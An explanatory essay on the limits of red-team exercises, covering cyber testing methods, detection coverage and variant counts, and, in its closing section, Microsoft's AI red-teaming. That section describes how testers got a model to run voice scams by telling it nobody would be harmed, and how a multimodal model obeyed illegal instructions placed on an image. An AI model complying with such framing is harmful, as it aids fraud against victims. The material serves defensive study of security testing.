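# What red-team exercises can and cannot tell defenders

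## What a red-team exercise is and what defenders want to learn from it

A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a set of programs, that attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to inform the system's defenders. In computer security, the team typically breaks into an organisation's network, tries to reach something valuable without setting off an alarm, and then reports how it went. The report usually explains what happened much more clearly than what it means. In *Why Red Teams Can’t Answer Defenders’ Most Important Questions* (2024), the security researcher Jared Atkinson argued that defenders cannot tell from the result alone how good their defences are. If they never noticed the red team, their defences may be poor, or the team may have used the one method they had not prepared for. If they did notice it, their detection may be thorough, or the team may have picked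 a method they happened to know.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent a red team against two organisations, one in government services and one in water supply, and published the findings in August 2026 so that others could learn from them (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). According to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the team used comparable techniques on both. The government services organisation noticed nothing. The water organisation spotted the early attempts and isolated the affected machines, so the testers had to continue as if they had already got in, and from there they still took over its whole network domain. The water organisation can fairly conclude that its staff stop break-ins of the kind the team tried, but it still faces Atkinson's puzzle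 of whether they would stop a different kind.

### Terms and origins

A red team is a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack, according to the official US definition reproduced in the *red team* glossary entry of NIST, the American standards agency. It aims to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders, who are called the blue team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* also defines "blue team" as specialists who review a customer's network and recommend fixes, and it describes a neutral white team that referees the exercise.

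Penetration testing is hard to distinguish from red teaming. NIST's *penetration testing* defines it as mimicking real attacks to look for ways around the security features of an application, system or network, which could also describe red teaming. SpecterOps, a firm that sells both services, complains in *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) that some vendors use the two names interchangeably. It distinguishes them by stealth. Its penetration testers don't try to avoid detection, because that would slow the search for weaknesses. Its red teams do hide, and the defenders don't know that a test is under way, so the exercise also tests their ability to notice and respond. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs compulsory tests at large banks, insurers and other financial firms, distinguishes them by scope. A penetration test often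 examines a single system in isolation, while a red-team test covers an entire organisation, including its people and processes. In purple teaming, red and blue teams work together openly.

Official definitions also differ on how much an exercise delivers. The one above refers to demonstrating, while NIST's entry for *red team exercise* refers to a "comprehensive assessment" of an organisation's security capability. One successful attack is enough for a demonstration, but a comprehensive assessment would take a great many attacks, and much of the argument about red teaming starts from that difference.

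Red teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century and, in the United States, to simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the government during the Cold War. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), commanders assigned some of their own forces to play the enemy, and red stood for the Soviet Union. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan. This broader kind of red teaming still exists alongside the technical kind. Computer security had red teams by the 1990s. Michael Skroch started one in 1996 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, according to Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*. In June 1997, the National Security Agency played the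 attacker in a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. AI developers adopted red teaming later.

AI red teamers look for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, usually by interacting with a system repeatedly and adapting to its replies. Many exercises target the safeguards that keep a system from helping with harmful requests. In these, testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets an answer the safeguards should have blocked. Someone then has to decide whether the answer was harmful, whereas a tester who breaks into a database knows the attack worked. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, since real attackers go for the weakest part of a system whether or not it is the AI model. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about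 cyber red teams. None of the AI papers described planning before the engagement, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Opponents answer that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose an insurer hires a red team, and its head of security first asks the team to assess the company's security posture. SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) lists that request among its examples of weak objectives, because nobody could tell when the team had achieved it. The two sides instead agree to test whether an attacker who controls an ordinary office laptop could reach the database of customers' claims. They don't specify a route, because a team told to obtain an administrator's password might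 spend weeks on that and miss an easier way to the data.

The statement of work records the objective, and the rules of engagement fix how the team may pursue it. Sinha and colleagues describe these rules as covering the scope, the attacker the team is to play, the lines it must not cross, and the legal protection for testers who act in good faith. In this exercise, the rules forbid the team to alter any claim and allow it six weeks. The European Commission wants at least twelve weeks for the active phase of a test under its regulation. Only three managers know about the exercise. According to the European rules, which call such a group the control team, secrecy matters because staff who expect a test are more alert than usual, which changes the result.

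The insurer gives the testers a laptop with a clerk's account, so they start inside its network. This is called assumed breach. SpecterOps begins its engagements this way because breaking in from outside can use up much of the time and leave the defenders' response untested. But the insurer learns nothing about how hard it would be to get hold of the laptop.

In the second week the testers copy stored passwords from the laptop's memory without setting off an alarm. One password belongs to a technician who once repaired the machine. They use it to log in to a file server at night, which raises an alert, but an analyst mistakes the login for maintenance and closes the alert. In the fourth week they cannot get past a barrier between the office network and the database, so the control team gives them an account on the far side. This help is called a leg-up, and the European Commission permits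 it when testers cannot advance on their own and no reasonable alternative exists, including when time is short. In the fifth week they open a dummy record in the claims database and stop.

Their report describes the attack in order, with times, tools and the traces each step left. It also covers root causes, such as the technician's password that stayed in memory and the night shift's habit of closing alerts unread. Afterwards the testers and the blue team replay the attack together, and the blue team writes a new detection rule for the password theft.

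### Four questions

What the insurer now knows for certain is narrow. These testers reached the database from a laptop that the company gave them, by this route, with help at one point. The people who paid for the exercise want to know more, and their questions come down to four:

1. Is there a way in?
2. How much of what attackers could do would we catch?
3. How likely is a real attacker to succeed?
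4. Are we safer than before?

A single success shows that there is a way in, at least from the point where the testers started. Sandia's *Assessment Choices* advises owners who only need to know whether a way in exists to buy a penetration test. One usually does exist. Ruth Duggan, who led Sandia's red team, reported in Sandia's news release that the team had found specific weaknesses in every system. If that is typical, defenders can learn little about how one organisation compares with another just from knowing that a red team got in, and the useful finding is where the weakness is.

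How much the defenders would catch is a question of coverage, which is the share of attack methods that a defence detects or stops. That share can be measured against all possible methods or only those attackers would actually use, and the two results can differ greatly because attackers may favour a few methods out of thousands. The insurer saw one password theft go unnoticed and one odd login raise an alert, which is a result about those two events only. SpecterOps asks a narrower question, which is whether specific attacker behaviours would trigger detection and at what point in the attack the defenders would become aware. An exercise can answer that for the behaviours it includes.

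To estimate how likely a real attacker is to succeed, the insurer would need facts from outside the exercise. A real attacker would have to want the claims data, get hold of a laptop, and pass the barrier without help. The testers skipped the step of getting a laptop and had help with the barrier, so their success is evidence about only part of the path. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), a set of teaching slides, treats the degree of threat as a composite of separate measures of the adversary, the vulnerabilities, the protections and the consequences. A red team can contribute to several of these measures, but it cannot complete the measure of vulnerabilities because, according to the slides, there is inherently "an uncounted set of unknown vulnerabilities".

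To learn whether it is safer than before, the insurer has to compare exercises, and the number of findings is a poor basis for comparison. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* reports that the software company couldn't tell from such counts whether it was getting better at stopping real adversaries. Measuring how well the blue team detected, contained and removed the red team proved more valuable. Even these measures are hard to compare from year to year. Sandia's *Red Team Methodology* raises the problem that red teams learn from each assessment. If the insurer hires the same testers next year, they will already know its network, and that might be the only reason they succeed faster. A new team would have different skills, which would also make the results harder to compare.

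### The attacker model

All four questions depend on another, "Secure from whom?", which Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007) put to managers taking their course at Sandia in *Red Teaming for Program Managers*. They define red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. "Adversary-based" means that the assessment accounts for the motivation, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means of one or more adversaries. A simplified description of an adversary in these terms is called an attacker model. Security specialists often say "threat model", which may also describe the system and its weak points. The Sandia slides add the attacker's willingness to take risks, need for stealth, available time, team size and any insider access. They treat money as a multiplier of the other resources because it does nothing by itself.

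Like any model, a red-team exercise leaves things out, so even a flawless one can simulate the wrong attacker. The insurer's testers played an outsider with a stolen laptop who wanted to stay hidden. They did not play a claims clerk with a grudge, who already has access to the database and would need none of the outsider's methods.

*Red Team Methodology* asks how anyone can know that a red team accurately models the adversaries of concern. It answers with a picture of all the harmful actions that someone might take against a system. No single adversary or red team is capable of all of them. In this picture, Red Team A can imitate Adversaries A and B, while Red Team B can imitate only Adversary B, so an owner who worries about Adversary C has to find another team or combine several. Even a team that could imitate an adversary may not use that adversary's full range of behaviour in a given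 exercise. The owner would not find out without an explicit model to compare against and a record of what the team did.

A red team's equipment also limits which attackers it can imitate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank that tests its vault. A red team with lockpicks and rope can imitate a cat burglar. To imitate a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, it needs personnel files, and the lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. Software for AI red teaming has similar limits. A tool for tricking an AI office assistant into leaking data by email does not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys files unprompted. Sinha and colleagues report that AI red teams often do not state what kind of attacker they assume. Critics of jailbreak research, for instance, have objected that an attacker might find the content a jailbreak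 produces with a web search.

Sandia has moved partly away from imitating attackers. Sandia's *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes a method that begins with the system's design and "nightmare consequences", the outcomes its owner most fears. Assessors build profiles of likely attackers and use them to judge which weaknesses matter. The earliest assessments were purely adversarial, but Sandia's *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments* describes a later shift towards working with the owner's staff, who share documents and explain how things run. This cooperation helps assessors find more attack paths in the time available. Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) warns that red teams attacking systems in realistic conditions usually have less time to prepare than real adversaries. But cooperation makes the assessment less realistic in another way, since an outside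 attacker would not get the documents. Sandia recommends these assessments to owners who want a qualitative measure of security, which is much less informative than a rate or a probability.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

An attacker model identifies who attacks, and most defenders describe what attackers do using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American research organisation MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a general way of achieving that goal, such as copying passwords from where a computer's system keeps them. A procedure is a specific implementation. For example, an attacker might use PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into the process that handles logins and read the passwords from its memory. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October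 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for office networks and cloud systems. Most entries come from public reports of real intrusions, so the catalogue has less information about intrusions that went unnoticed or that victims did not disclose.

A tick beside a technique does not mean that defenders are protected against every form of it. Even a single procedure can have many variants, which use different tools or different sequences of calls to the operating system. The insurer's testers stole passwords using one variant of one procedure. The blue team's new rule will catch that variant and perhaps similar ones, but on a chart with one box for the whole technique, the box would be filled in.

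Specialists disagree about how to respond to a gap this large. Atkinson argues that red teams try too few variants to measure a defence, and that defenders who want a measurement need a different kind of test. Others think this criticism is misplaced because red teaming is meant to find weaknesses, not to measure a defence. European financial regulators favour threat-led testing, in which the red team imitates specific attackers that intelligence has identified as likely. Still others argue that a red team should know the defence in detail and be stronger than any attacker the defender expects, because a defence that withstands such a team will also withstand weaker attackers.

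## The view that red teams test too few variants to measure a defence

Organisations buy most of their detection software and trust the seller's account of which attacks it will detect. In a May 2024 article for the news site Dark Reading, Atkinson described a conversation he has heard countless times. The red team reports how it broke in, the blue team objects that this shouldn't have been possible, and the red team shrugs, because the attack worked. The defenders then want to know what else the product misses. Atkinson values red teaming for other purposes but thinks it is the wrong way to answer that question.

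### What one attack leaves out

He argues that realism limits how much an exercise can test. A red team imitates an attack, so it studies the target, gets in, and then moves from machine to machine. At each stage it needs only one method that works. Once the insurer's testers had the technician's password, they had no reason to try other ways of stealing it. An exercise like theirs therefore tests only a few techniques, often in a single variant each. The defenders learn nothing about the techniques the team skipped, or about other variants of the ones it used.

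This would matter little if a result for one variant carried over to the rest. Whether it does depends on how the detection works, which an alert alone doesn't show. Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, demonstrates the problem in *Part 13* (2024), one of the company's long series of posts about detection. He imagines a red teamer who wants to find out which computers an administrator is using, and who could use either a script or a compiled add-on to the red team's own software. Both tools make the same request to Windows. He then compares two publicly available detection rules. The narrow rule raises an alert when the script's name appears in a particular log, and the broad rule does so whenever any program makes the underlying request. The script sets off both rules, but the add-on sets off only the broad one.

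Suppose the red teamer prefers scripts, and the defenders catch the attempt. They would have caught the add-on too if they have the broad rule, but not if they have only the narrow one. The alert looks the same to the red team either way, so Atkinson concludes that a single detected test is almost meaningless as evidence of coverage.

Defenders learn more from a missed attack than from a detected one. A rule that catches every form of a behaviour would have caught the form the red team used, so a miss proves that the defenders have no such rule working. One exercise can therefore disprove a vendor's claim to detect every form of a technique, but it can't confirm the claim.

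The problem is also worse for defenders who cannot read the rules they rely on. If the insurer's blue team wrote the rule that raised the alert, the team can read it to see whether it depends on the name of a tool. Atkinson is mainly concerned with commercial products whose makers keep their rules secret. Customers of those products can only infer how a rule works from what it catches, which takes more than one test.

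### Counting the variants

Atkinson attributes some of the confusion to people using "procedure" for everything below a technique, from a general plan to an exact command. In SpecterOps' *Part 6* (2022), he divides that level into functions, operations and procedures. A function, the smallest unit, is a service that the operating system offers to programs. Several functions often do the same job, which he calls an operation. A procedure is a sequence of operations that carries out a technique, or one of the narrower sub-techniques in ATT&CK. In his counts, a variant is one choice of function for each operation in a procedure.

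In SpecterOps' *Part 5* (2022), Atkinson counts the variants of one kind of password theft, which copies passwords from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. The simplest procedure has three operations: find the process, gain access to it, and read its memory. He had catalogued 21 functions for finding the process, 6 for gaining access and 8 for reading. An attacker can use any combination of them, which makes 21 × 6 × 8 = 1,008 variants. Another function gains access and reads the memory in a single call, which adds 21 variants, one for each way of finding the process. Three further procedures add an operation before the reading, which attackers can perform with 6, 28 or 4 known functions, depending on the procedure.

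| Procedure | Calculation | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Three operations | 21 × 6 × 8 | 1,008 |
| Three operations, with one function doing two of them | 21 × 1 | 21 |
| Extra operation with 6 functions | 21 × 6 × 6 × 8 | 6,048 |
| Extra operation with 28 functions | 21 × 6 × 28 × 8 | 28,224 |
| Extra operation with 4 functions | 21 × 6 × 4 × 8 | 4,032 |
| **Total** | | **39,333** |

Atkinson treats the top two rows as one procedure, so the 39,333 variants belong to only four procedures. How thorough a test appears depends greatly on whether one counts variants or procedures. Ten tests would cover 0.03% of the variants, but if chosen well they could include all four procedures.

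The total also depends on how much Atkinson had catalogued. Earlier in the same series he had put it at 192, because he knew only 4 functions for finding the process and assumed that there was a single procedure. Ten tests would have covered 5% of that total. His later total was about 200 times larger because he had added functions to his lists and read other researchers' accounts of methods that did not fit his single sequence. He warns that the four procedures are only the known ones and that the true number of variants is probably higher. Defenders therefore have no fixed total from which to calculate the percentage of variants they have covered.

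His colleague Luke Paine approached the same problem from the customer's side in *To Infinity and Beyond!* (2024), asking how much a customer learns about a detection product from each test. Suppose that a technique has six known procedures and the product either detects or misses each one. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of detections and misses. Each test of a new procedure eliminates half of the remaining combinations, so only one is left after six tests. But nobody knows how many procedures exist, so Paine concludes that no amount of testing can guarantee full coverage of a technique.

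After one test the customer still has no result for the other five procedures, so halving is less progress than it sounds. The calculation also assumes that one test settles a whole procedure, which Atkinson's example of the narrow and broad rules gives good reason to doubt. A customer could run all six tests and learn that the product detects nothing. Paine stresses that his figures describe how much the customer knows about the product, not how much the product detects.

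### Choosing tests that differ

If testers can run only a few variants, they should at least avoid repeating the same one, which is an easy mistake to make. In SpecterOps' *Part 7* (2022), Atkinson describes a common way of checking a new detection rule, which is to run several password-stealing tools and see whether the rule catches them. In his experience, these tools often call exactly the same functions in the same order, even though they may have different authors and be in different programming languages. Someone who runs four tools that make the same calls has tested only one variant out of 39,333.

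Atkinson calls such tools functional synonyms because, like "shut" and "close", they differ on the surface. Tools that call different functions but perform the same operations in the same order are procedural synonyms. Two tools can also follow different procedures and share only the sub-technique, for example when both take passwords from the memory of the same process. Testers can use these levels as a rough measure of similarity. They compare the tools' functions first, then move up until they reach a level where the tools match. The higher that level is, the less alike the tools are.

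For the password theft he analysed, Atkinson would choose test tools that follow different procedures. A rule that catches all of them has passed a much harder test than a rule that catches four functional synonyms, which all follow the same procedure. He says he doesn't know how to choose the best variant within each procedure.

However, testers sometimes need tests that are nearly alike. In the SpecterOps post about the narrow and broad rules, Atkinson recommends following a detected test with another that differs in a known way, so that a changed result points to its cause. If a rule catches a script but misses a compiled tool that makes the same request, the rule probably depends on something specific to scripts. He calls this triangulation. It works only if the same rule catches both tools. When separate rules catch them, he assumes that each rule detects only its own tool until further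 tests show otherwise.

In *A New Approach to Purple Team Assessments*, a guest article on a security news site, Atkinson (2024) compares choosing test cases with sampling a population for a medical trial, and asks for a sample that is both representative and diverse. It is hard to have both. In a random sample of the 39,333 variants, about 72% would come from the procedure whose extra operation has 28 functions, because that multiplies the combinations. Ten random picks would miss the simplest procedure about three times out of four. Testers can avoid this by taking a few variants from each procedure, but then the share that the defence catches does not estimate its coverage of all variants, let alone of real attacks. Testers still learn which kinds of change the defence can cope with, and they can act on that without a percentage.

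### Testing one technique at a time

To check detection, Atkinson recommends testing techniques separately, with several test cases for each, rather than running whole attacks. He gives the security company Red Canary's open-source Atomic Testing as an example. Champion (2025) explains in *Practical Purple Teaming* that this approach breaks an attack into individual techniques or procedures and removes the dependencies between them. In a full exercise, the insurer's testers could log in to the file server only because they had already stolen a password. If the defenders had blocked the theft, the exercise might never have shown how the night shift handled a suspicious login. In separate tests, the testers would try the login anyway, using an account created for the purpose.

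Atkinson compares a red-team exercise to a scrimmage (a practice match in American football) and separate tests to practising individual plays. Most plays won't come up in any one scrimmage, but the team still needs to practise them. He recommends that organisations run both red-team exercises and separate tests.

Atkinson also hopes that purple teams will adopt this method, but he doesn't think cooperation is enough. In *Blue Team Con Going Atomic*, ajpc500 writes that many people think of a purple-team exercise as close to a red-team operation that the defenders partly know about. Such an exercise still follows a single path. In Atkinson's version, the team chooses the techniques it wants to assess, catalogues their variants as well as it can, and runs a varied sample. He advises customers to ask a purple-team provider how many test cases it will run for each behaviour, how it selects them,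 and whether they reflect the range of possible variation. Separate tests don't automatically meet this standard. Paine observes that people who use Red Canary's tests often run one variation of a technique and assume they have full coverage, although the tests weren't designed to be used that way.

SpecterOps sells an assessment based on these ideas. According to SpecterOps' *Purple Team Assessment* (2026), the testers examine one technique a day and run a selection of its variants. For each variant, they check whether the defence stopped it, whether it raised an alert, and whether the sensors recorded anything useful. The last check helps the customer decide what to fix. If the sensors recorded an attack that raised no alert, the blue team may only need to write a better rule, but if the sensors recorded nothing, the team needs another source of data first. The testers also work out how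 much they have to change an attack before the defence fails.

Testing in this depth limits how many techniques an assessment can cover. At one technique a day, an assessment lasting two working weeks covers ten of the 227 techniques in ATT&CK. A red team may use more than ten in one attack, but it tests them far less thoroughly. SpecterOps concentrates on the techniques that attackers use most, so the gap is less serious than it looks. But the customer still has no results for the other 217 techniques, and Atkinson objects to the same kind of gap in red-team exercises.

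Atkinson also has a commercial interest in the argument. When it launched the service in September 2023, eight months before his Dark Reading article, SpecterOps (2023) advertised it as answering a question "overlooked by red team assessments and pentesting". The announcement made the same points about thousands or millions of variants and the false sense of security that comes from testing only a few. But SpecterOps also sells red-team exercises, so Atkinson is criticising one of its own services as well as those of its competitors. Readers can also check his arithmetic. Still, the huge counts that make the sales pitch so striking are the part of his argument that needs the most qualification.

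### Why the large counts overstate the problem

Atkinson himself gives the best reason to discount large counts of variants. In SpecterOps' *Part 8* (2023), he counts 900 variants of one method of running code inside another program, but explains that most of the differences between them are irrelevant to defenders. Functions that do the same job tend to sit in layers. A program calls one near the surface, which calls another further down, and so on to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most modern sensors record activity there, so they usually produce the same record whichever function the attacker started with, and the 900 variants look like a single procedure to the defender.

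Products differ in how much of this they record. In SpecterOps' *Part 9* (2023), Atkinson compares two sensors on the same attack, which consists of four operations. A commercial Microsoft product has a type of record for each operation, but it filters two of these types so heavily that they are of little use against this attack. A free sensor records only two of the operations, though its users can choose what it keeps. A customer therefore can't assume that a sensor deep in the system records every step. But the gaps are in operations, so a tester can look for them without trying hundreds of combinations of functions.

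Even a defence that records every operation can miss a variant if its only rules are like the narrow one, which depends on a script's name. Tests therefore need some variety below the level of the procedure. They need far fewer than 39,333 cases, though, because most of the variants differ in ways that neither the sensors nor the rules respond to.

Figures from another company suggest that a few tests may be enough to expose a serious gap. Picus, which sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million of them in live corporate systems in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that defences blocked one well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it used its best-known method, 17% of the time when it used a less familiar one, and only 3% of the time when it used a third. A red team that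 tried only one method could have reassured most of these organisations or alarmed them, depending on which it chose. Atkinson is therefore right that a single path can mislead, but a tester could have discovered the difference with three well-chosen tests.

The raw counts also give every variant equal weight. Atkinson argues that with so many options, a real attacker is unlikely to use the same variant as the red team. This would follow if attackers chose more or less at random, but in the SpecterOps series he writes that malware usually relies on the functions Microsoft documents for software developers, because they are stable and easy to learn, unless its author has a particular reason to avoid them. Red teams can read the same documentation, so they and real attackers may well use the same variant far more often than once in 39,333 times.

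The insurer's new detection rule shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose it catches every variant of the simplest procedure and nothing else. It then covers 1,029 of the 39,333 variants, or 2.6%. It also covers one of the four known procedures, or 25%. If nine out of ten attackers who steal passwords in this way use the simplest procedure, it catches 90% of their attempts. All three percentages are correct, but only the last measures how often the rule would work in practice. That percentage depends on which procedures attackers use, which defenders can't learn by counting functions, and it could change quickly if attackers found out about the rule.

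### A unit between the technique and the variant

Techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring a defence, and some of the evidence comes from researchers who don't sell assessments. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products from October 2022. Each product had rules for between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's techniques, but only about a quarter when the researchers left out rules that the makers rated as low or medium risk. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Roughly one technique in ten had a single rule, while one product had 142 rules for one technique.

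The university team then looked at 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two of the rule sets had rules for. Some of these rules detected overlapping behaviour but were labelled with different techniques, so two products could catch the same attack and claim coverage of different techniques. Complete coverage was also unrealistic. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, in some cases because the activity takes place outside the organisation's computers, for instance on social media. The researchers concluded that technique coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect. Some customers have come to a similar view. The programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* includes a talk by Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group on why procedures matter more than techniques.

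In his Dark Reading article, Atkinson complained that the industry had no good system for naming and classifying the detail below a technique, and admitted that he was still struggling with how to build test cases. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since produced a classification. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a catalogue of "implementations", ways of carrying out a technique that differ in behaviour and not just in the tool or command. An organisation whose rules can detect two of a technique's eight known implementations scores 2/8.

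Feffer's method also rates each detection for robustness, which is how hard it would be for an attacker to avoid triggering it, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. Atkinson's counts don't measure precision, so a defence can score well on variants without it. A rule that raised an alert at every login would catch every attacker who logged in. But analysts would stop reading the alerts within a week, and the insurer's night shift was already closing alerts unread.

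The center's software reads the text of detection rules and doesn't run any attacks. This makes it practical to assess a large collection of rules at once, but the software can't assess rules that a seller keeps secret, so customers of those products still need tests of the kind Atkinson recommends. It also doesn't show whether a sensor was working during an attack or whether anyone responded to the alert. The center built its catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and Red Canary's tests, so the eight in a score of 2/8 counts only known implementations, and a method known only to its inventor would not lower the score.

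## The view that red teaming finds weaknesses and was never a measurement

A red teamer can accept Atkinson's count of variants and still see nothing wrong with the exercise. Sampling matters for estimating a share, such as the share of password thefts that a product detects, but a red team only needs to find one way in. If the insurer's managers believe that nobody can copy an administrator's password from an office laptop unnoticed, a team that does it once has proved them wrong, however many other methods it never tried.

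A successful red-team attack is what mathematicians call an existence proof, because it shows that a weakness exists by producing an example. The example doesn't have to be typical, so good testers go straight to the places where they expect the defence to be weakest. Such a biased choice would ruin a survey, but it helps testers find weaknesses faster.

An existence proof covers only what the testers did. The insurer's team needed help at the barrier, so it didn't prove that a path runs all the way from the laptop to the claims data. The managers may still believe that the barrier works, because the exercise didn't refute that. The summary "testers reached the claims database" would be true but easy to misread, because it leaves out the help.

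### Why failed attacks prove so little

Programmers knew this argument decades before companies hired red teams. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could be sure that a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers worked. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), at a few tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can try only a tiny sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs, and urged programmers to develop a proof of correctness together with the program.

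The rule has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the number of inputs is finite. A red team can't do this, because nobody can list everything an intruder might try against an insurer. The list would have to include the habits of the technician who repairs the laptops. Dijkstra also advised looking inside the mechanism, which defenders can sometimes do. Atkinson, for example, works out from a sensor's position that hundreds of variants will look the same to it.

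Dijkstra's notes also give a reason to expect red teams to succeed. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly pᴺ. With a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the program has only a 37% chance of being correct. An intruder usually needs several flaws that connect, so this calculation does not apply directly to a network, but it helps explain why Sandia's red team found weaknesses in every system it assessed.

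Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), found a similar asymmetry in security as a whole. People can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but they can't observe that it is secure, because that would mean nothing bad will ever happen. Herley had used the same six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password is safe, but it also doesn't refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it.

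A single break-in can therefore refute the claim that a set of measures is sufficient. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that new information can only add defences, and red teams supply much of that information. The insurer's report gives it reasons to clear old passwords from memory and to change how the night shift handles alerts. No report could give it a comparable reason to drop a measure, since one that the testers bypassed might have stopped somebody else. The list of recommended defences grows with each exercise, and according to Herley, defenders who justify measures this way have no systematic way to rank them.

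His argument depends on the claim having no deadline. The insurer can check the claim "These testers will not reach the database within six weeks," and the testers' failure would confirm it. Logic alone can't settle how much that result should raise anyone's confidence about other attackers and later months, because that is a question of probability.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues, more constructively, that security claims should develop through counterexamples. It draws on two philosophers, Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories advance when evidence refutes them, and Imre Lakatos, who described mathematical theorems as developing in much the same way. The insurer used to believe that an intruder on a clerk's laptop would stay on that laptop. It could now make the narrower claim that the intruder would stay there as long as no technician's password remained in memory, and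 the next red team could attack that claim.

### What else a successful attack reveals

The strongest practical argument for this view is that finding a path shows defenders what to fix, as well as that the path exists. In its advice on objectives, SpecterOps suggests that clients ask beforehand what they would do if the red team succeeded. If they would fix something or invest in detection, the objective is probably a good one. If they "probably wouldn't change anything", it is not worth pursuing. By this test, an exercise is useful if it changes a decision. If testers manage to copy a software company's source code, the company knows it has to close the route they took, and it doesn't need to know what percentage of all routes that represents.

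Exercises also expose false assumptions. An organisation may assume that the machines running its new AI assistant are isolated from the rest of its network, and a single intruder who crosses over disproves this. But the organisation has to decide in advance which assumption to test. SpecterOps describes an engagement so broad that the customer's managers came away with different ideas of what it was supposed to prove, although the technical findings were sound. The firm now builds each engagement around one primary objective.

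Red-team exercises can also find weaknesses in how people respond. SpecterOps' *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026) describes security teams that correctly identified the red team's traffic to a malicious internet domain but needed 24 to 48 hours to block it. By then the testers had moved to another domain and continued undetected. Another client blocked a whole cloud storage service in response to suspicious traffic, and had to undo this because it disrupted the business.

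Findings of this kind probably apply to other attacks better than the finding that a password theft was detected. The same people have to approve blocking a domain whichever tool contacted it, so a company can learn that approval takes two days without testing thousands of attack variants.

The SpecterOps post calls covert engagements like the insurer's "measurement", which seems to contradict the view that red teaming isn't one. The post uses the word to distinguish engagements that find out how a team performs from practice sessions meant to improve its performance. In a practice session, the defenders know about the attack, respond in real time and have room to make mistakes. The figure of 48 hours is a measurement in the ordinary sense, but it isn't an estimate of how often the team would stop an intruder, which is what Atkinson's defenders want. Red teams measure many particular things,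 so the view is easier to defend if it is only that they don't measure a share or a probability.

### Red teaming and benchmarking at Microsoft

AI developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs that they can give to many models and score in the same way. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, insist that red teaming is different from benchmarking. They work at Microsoft, whose AI red team had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they cover only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm or harms specific to one product.

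In one operation, the team tested whether a language model could run scams by voice. They wrote a prompt that told the model nobody would be harmed and described some persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The demonstration showed that a scammer could build such a system from readily available parts, but not how many people would fall for it. In another operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on top of a picture.

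Testers learn less from a single successful attack on an AI model than from one on a network. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a prompt that produces a harmful answer may not work the next time, and testers have little idea why it worked or which other prompts would. They may not even agree that the answer was harmful. Testers can usually reproduce and explain a flaw in ordinary software, and its severity is easier to judge.

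Separating red teaming from benchmarking is useful, but testers have good reasons to combine them. Microsoft's red team sometimes takes measurements. It uses an automated tool called PyRIT to run attacks in large numbers, partly to estimate how likely a failure is. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it submitted each prompt, including one about a secretary talking to a boss, 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. With 50 pictures, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a strong bias on that prompt, but the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

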